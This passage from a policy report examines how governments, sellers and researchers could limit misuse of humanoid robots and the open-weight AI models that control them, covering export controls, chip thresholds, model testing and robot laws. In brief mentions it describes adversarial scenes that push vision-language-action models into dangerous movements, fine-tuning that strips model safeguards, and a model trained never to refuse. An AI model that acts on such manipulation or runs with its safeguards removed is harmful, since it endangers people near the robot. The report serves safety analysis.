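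The ban on live identification does not cover searches of recorded video. Police who film a demonstration on Saturday and search the footage for faces on Monday are subject to looser rules, though they still need authorisation and a link to a crime. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a security service could run the same software on the same cameras, subject only to national law and human rights law. Constantin points out that a European AI company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, because the Act would not support its refusal.

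Export controls are meant to keep surveillance technology from governments that would use it for repression, as the Chinese authorities have used facial recognition. Under the EU's 2021 rules on dual-use goods, exporters need a licence for listed items, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls. A government can also require one for unlisted "cyber-surveillance" technology if a buyer may use it for internal repression. But that category covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. An ordinary, visible camera network may fall outside it, even if the buyer later adds facial recognition software.

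The United States mainly restricts particular companies. In 2019 it put the Chinese firms Hikvision, SenseTime and several others on a trade blacklist over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them controlled technology, but the blacklist does not stop the firms from selling their own products to third countries. China, the largest exporter of surveillance AI in the data that Beraja and colleagues collected, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. These controls largely do not cover software that anyone can download, so a government that cannot buy a finished system may be able to assemble one from open-weight models and ordinary cameras.

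## Rules for general-purpose robots and the models inside them

Someone who downloads a model and installs it on a robot does not sign a contract with an AI company, so limits like Anthropic's cannot bind them. Other rules could apply to the model, the robot, the companies and researchers who supply the parts, or the owner's conduct. Most of these rules are only proposals, and the few that governments have enacted mainly concern product safety and imports.

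### Testing a model that may get a body

AI companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, on the assumption that its abilities depend mainly on its training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model can also gain abilities after release, for instance when users give it better tools or more computing time. They use the term "embodiment gain" for what a model gains when someone connects it to sensors and motors. A mistake that would misinform a chatbot's reader could make a robot pour from the wrong bottle.

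Chatbot tests can miss such dangers because they cover only typed requests and written replies. A robot's planner can combine harmless skills into a harmful plan, and it also responds to what its cameras see. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could arrange a scene that leads a vision-language-action model to make a dangerous movement, and that defences that check only images or only text would not catch it. The danger also depends on the robot's body, since a model that is harmless in a small robot that lifts 2 kilograms could kill someone if it drove a forklift.

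No developer can test every combination of model, robot and workplace. Five models, 30 robots and 40 kinds of workplace make 6,000 combinations. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to work with hardware makers, and want companies that build much more capable systems on top of a model to share responsibility for testing them. They also describe a shift from asking what a model can do at its best to asking what a particular kind of user could do with it, given a certain amount of time and money. The second question suits robots because a hobbyist with a weekend and an army with 200 engineers would build very different machines around the same model.

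One objection is that testing the model remains the best use of effort, because the model limits what any system built on it can do. In XDOF's recent robot tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra, which partly supports this objection. Goemans and colleagues accept that model tests still matter and want to add to them. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that use its models, but their point about testing does not depend on who makes it.

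### What remains controllable after release

A developer can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, explains that users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it further. Users can also weaken them by accident. This is a particular problem in robotics, because engineers who adapt an open language model to a robot have to train it further on recorded movements. That training could teach the robot to fold shirts well but also stop it from refusing harmful orders, without the engineers noticing.

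Some controls remain. The developer can keep its next model private, websites can stop hosting the files, and regulators can set conditions for companies that sell products built on the model. Cloud companies could check who rents their computers, though Goemans and colleagues see serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles to monitoring customers. Those checks would not cover a model small enough to run on the robot.

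CFG wants developers to publish a model's parameters only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable, with stricter conditions for more capable models. It also points out that the main weakness of leaving this decision to each company is that one can publish a model much like one that another has withheld as too dangerous. Shared rules are still rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in the area that includes supply chains and open-source software.

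### Building limits into the robot

A robot's maker can restrict what the machine does, whichever model runs on it. Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection. The first is safe design, in which a robot with a serious fault moves somewhere harmless and waits, and people monitor the critical points of hazardous work. The second is security against hacking and hardware tampering. The third is law, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and outright bans.

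Vermeer and colleagues also borrow the cybersecurity principle that a machine should have only the functions its job requires. A robot that inspects pipes may need no hands, and one that delivers towels in a hotel may need little strength. Regulators would ask makers to justify each extra ability. Sensitive places would have stricter rules. For example, they would keep even robot vacuum cleaners out of the Oval Office.

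This principle conflicts with the main reason for buying a humanoid, that one machine can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues admit that the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous, and that there are "few—if any" comprehensive restrictions without an economic cost. Bans also require governments and companies to agree first that they are worth the cost, inspectors may be unable to check so many robots, and a company can design a product that obeys a ban's wording while defeating its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues discuss the costs of restrictions in general but do not estimate them for each option, so the last column of this table goes further than they do.

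| Option | What it is meant to prevent | Likely cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI) in robot controllers | A highly capable AI using the robot in forbidden ways | The robot copes with fewer unfamiliar jobs |
| Software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | Hijacking through a remote update | Urgent repairs wait until the robot docks |
| Receivers for shutdown and keep-away signals | Harm from a robot that has already gone wrong | A thief with the codes could stop many robots at once |
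| Limits on speed, reach and strength | Injuries from collisions or a tight grip | The robot can do less heavy or urgent work |
| No armed, AGI-enabled general-purpose robots for civilians | A hijacker gaining a weapon along with the robot | Owners can add weapons in private |

The reach of the ban on AGI in controllers depends on the threshold regulators set. If they waited for full AGI, the ban might cover no robot on sale today. A lower threshold could cover general models like GPT-6 Astra, but these models make robots adaptable. Vermeer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a general AI may design a specialised controller, with a person's approval, but may not run the robot itself. A factory could accept this more easily than a household that wants one robot to cook, clean and look after a grandparent.

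Updating robots by wire at their charging stations would usually delay an urgent repair by only a few hours, because a humanoid with a two-hour battery has to recharge several times a day. But the wire would not help if an attacker had corrupted the update at the manufacturer, because the charging stations would deliver it to every robot. A manufacturer could reduce that danger by sending each update to 1% of its robots first and waiting a few days before updating the rest, but this would also delay urgent repairs to the other 99%.

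US rules from October 2025 effectively stopped makers from changing the software of devices on a security blacklist, even to repair flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*, the government then waived the rule because devices without repairs could become less secure over time.

Shutdown receivers would help most if they worked separately from the robot's main computer, because a hijacker who controlled that computer could otherwise make it ignore the signal. Vermeer and colleagues recognise that stopping is not always safe, since a drone that switches off in mid-air falls on whatever is below. They propose that a faulty robot's first priority be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to move to a safe place to await repair.

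A ban on civilian use of armed general-purpose robots has the best balance of benefit and cost. Few households or shops need a robot with a gun, so the economic loss would be small, and anyone who hijacked a robot would have to find a weapon for it. Vermeer and colleagues would still let armies use such robots, and the ban would not stop a robot from picking up a kitchen knife.

### Promises by sellers

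In October 2022 six robotics companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin list them as Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics, ANYbotics and Open Robotics. The companies promised not to arm their own robots or help others do so and, where possible, to check what customers planned to do with them. They also asked governments for regulation. AGIBOT, which shipped the most humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, is not on the list.

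The pledge has not kept the signatories' products away from weapons. US Marines reportedly fired a rocket launcher from a Unitree robot dog in 2023. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that resembled a Unitree model. There is no evidence that Unitree fitted either weapon, so the company may have kept its promise while its customers armed its robots. A promise that covers only the seller's own conduct has little effect when its robots can be resold to anyone.

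Sellers could enforce such promises through their terms of sale. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that a company could cut off, sue or blacklist a customer who misuses its technology, or refuse them software updates. They say Boston Dynamics already does some of this. Refusing updates is a poor punishment for someone who has armed a robot, because it leaves a dangerous machine easier to hijack. Refusing to sell spare parts would be safer, and would hurt an armed group that needs its robots to keep working for months.

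### Restraint by researchers

Righetti and Boulanin also want roboticists to take more responsibility for what they publish. The main preprint servers for biology and medicine screen papers for security risks, but robotics has no similar practice. They propose a roadmap with four parts:

1. Universities would teach dual-use risks and cybersecurity within ordinary robotics courses, for instance while students design a particular robot.
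2. Funders, journals and conferences would reward or require an assessment of how others could misuse the work.
3. The field would rank research by risk, screen the most dangerous papers and restrict access to the most dangerous code.
4. Roboticists would agree on uses they will not support, and put these limits into software licences.

Righetti and Boulanin give an example of an assessment that scores the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. Software that steers a drone by camera might score 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and the resulting 6 would mean strong precautions are needed. A theoretical paper that scores 1 for each would need none. Because the scores are partly subjective, Righetti and Boulanin want people with different interests to take part in the assessments.

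Researchers would have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In a staged release, they publish part of their work and watch for misuse before releasing more. This gives them time, but they cannot take back what they have already published. With controlled access, only users who prove their identity and accept conditions get the software, much as companies that sell synthetic genes check their customers.

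Controlled access works best with few users. If each laboratory with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 laboratories and over 99% with 500. The method therefore suits a specialised program for coordinating drone swarms much better than it suits a robot model that thousands of companies want.

Righetti and Boulanin accept that companies or governments could use security as an excuse to close off research, and want clear rules against this. Their teaching proposals avoid that problem and need no international agreement, but teaching will not stop someone who already intends harm. Restricting code might stop such a person, but only if nobody else has published something similar.

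### Export controls on chips and robots

Governments could also try to restrict access to the necessary computers, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would not stop autonomous weapons. Their example was the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms and whose onboard computer performs 100 trillion operations a second. They concluded that an American export threshold from 2023, set at 4,800, was 48 times as high.

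The comparison overstates the gap, because the American rule multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. At 8 bits per operation, the drone's computer scores at most 800, or one-sixth of the threshold. That is still far below the threshold, so the conclusion of Simmons-Edler and colleagues holds. They also expected Chinese companies to produce an equivalent computer soon.

Robots' computers have since come much closer to the threshold. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots launched in August 2025, performs about 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. Its score is therefore about 4,100. A slightly faster successor would pass the 4,800 threshold, although the American rules are more lenient towards chips that are not designed for data centres. The United States also loosened its policy in January 2026, when it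 began to consider sales to China of some chips with scores of up to 21,000, case by case.

The conclusion is different for some users who need larger models. The Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 200 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but not for one with a trillion. It can read only about 273 gigabytes a second from that memory, so a 200-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every word would produce fewer than three words a second. That might be fast enough to plan the next task, but it is far too slow to move an arm.

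Chip controls could therefore slow a state that wants to train or run very large models for thousands of robots. They would hardly affect a group with ten robots, which could run a small model on board or rent access to a large one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would rather protect finished weapon models and the military data used to train them. This makes more sense for a drone that has to recognise tanks than for a humanoid, which can learn from civilian data how to open doors and carry boxes.

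Controls on the robots themselves would depend mainly on China, whose companies ship almost all the world's humanoids. China's drone rules are a precedent. Since September 2024 it has forbidden companies to export civilian drones that they know are for military use, yet both armies in Ukraine have kept flying Chinese drones. Humanoids are larger, rarer and more expensive than drones, so customs officers would have a better chance of tracing them, at least while annual sales are in the tens of thousands.

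### Laws in force and laws proposed

Few laws mention humanoids, and those that do mostly concern where they come from.

| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Machinery Regulation, with safety requirements for robots | Enacted in 2023; applies from 20 January 2027 |
| United States | Block on new foreign-made mobile robots | In force since 28 July 2026 |
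| United States | Ban on flying armed drones without official permission | In force since 2018; covers only aircraft |
| United States | Ban on military use of Chinese humanoids | Passed by the House in July; not law |
| United States | American Security Robotics Act, on purchases by federal agencies | Introduced in April; not law |
| China | Gun law that bars almost all private ownership | In force; covers a gun on a robot like any other gun |

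The European regulation comes closest to a general safety law for robots. According to Perlo and colleagues, it covers emergency stops, materials and machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. It also forbids machines from acting outside their defined task and area of movement. This rule works for a robot that welds car doors, but a humanoid that accepts any spoken order has no obvious defined task. If its maker defines the task as "housework", the rule may forbid very little.

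Perlo and colleagues also find that nobody has decided who should certify such robots. Laboratories that test locks and materials cannot easily judge how a model will behave in someone's home. The regulation requires makers to keep safety data for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. A maker that kept everything for a year would satisfy both, although Perlo and colleagues call the two requirements contradictory. The AI Act's main duties for AI in machinery will not apply before August 2027 at the earliest.

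The American block works through the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most devices that contain a radio. The FCC (2026) put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and robot dogs, on its list of security threats, regardless of the maker's nationality. New models generally cannot get approval, but approved models can stay on the market, and owners can keep their robots. In a separate notice, the FCC allowed approved robots to keep receiving software repairs until at least 1 January 2029.

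Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* lists hacking and dependence on foreign supply chains among the reasons for the block on foreign robots. These are real risks, but the exemptions suggest that the government also wants to protect American industry. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the Department of War can approve a foreign robot while its maker works to move production to the United States, and robots that qualify as domestic products are not covered. An American humanoid with poor security could therefore be easier to sell than a well-protected foreign one.

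The American bills would restrict only the government. Chen reports in the South China Morning Post that the U.S. House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would stop the armed forces from using Chinese humanoids. The House's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* would stop federal agencies from buying or operating certain ground robots. An amendment that a House member filed in June defines a robot broadly, counting any external device that controls it as part of it, which could include a laptop running the model.

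Aviation law could be a model for how governments might regulate the people who use robots. Perlo and colleagues note that European pilots of autonomous drones have to pass theoretical and practical tests, and that American drones must broadcast their identity and location. Vermeer and colleagues propose a similar beacon for robots. It would help the police find whoever was responsible for a dangerous robot in a public square. But a government could also use beacons in homes to locate millions of cameras and microphones, so a robot's beacon should stay off indoors unless the owner turns it on.

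### One buyer and an imported humanoid

Suppose an engineer in Ohio pays $60,000 for a programmable Chinese humanoid and installs an open-weight model that someone has trained never to refuse. The sale is still legal if the FCC approved that type of robot before 28 July; otherwise, the seller needs an exemption. The American block depends on where the robot was made, not on which model its owner installs. The bills would not affect the purchase, because the buyer is not a federal agency.

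From January, the manufacturer would have to show that the robot, as sold in Germany, met European safety requirements. Installing a new model could count as a substantial modification, and a business that made such a modification would take on the manufacturer's duties. But the regulation exempts private people who modify a machine for their own use. A hobbyist could therefore replace the software without having to repeat the safety assessment that covered it.

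The company that published the model can't take it back, and the robot's maker can only ask the buyer not to make dangerous modifications. Chip controls come too late because the computer is already inside the robot. Criminal law applies if the engineer threatens or injures someone, but the police may not learn about the modification until afterwards.

Some of RAND's options would help more than others. A rule requiring wired updates would stop a distant hacker but not the engineer, who owns the robot and could plug in a cable. A ban on AGI in controllers would be hard to enforce in a private garage. A separate shutdown receiver would work until the engineer found and removed it. Limits on strength would last longest if the maker used weaker motors instead of restricting strong ones with software, because changing the model would not make the robot stronger. The engineer would have to rebuild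 the arms, which takes more skill than downloading a file. But even a weak robot could carry a camera to someone's window.
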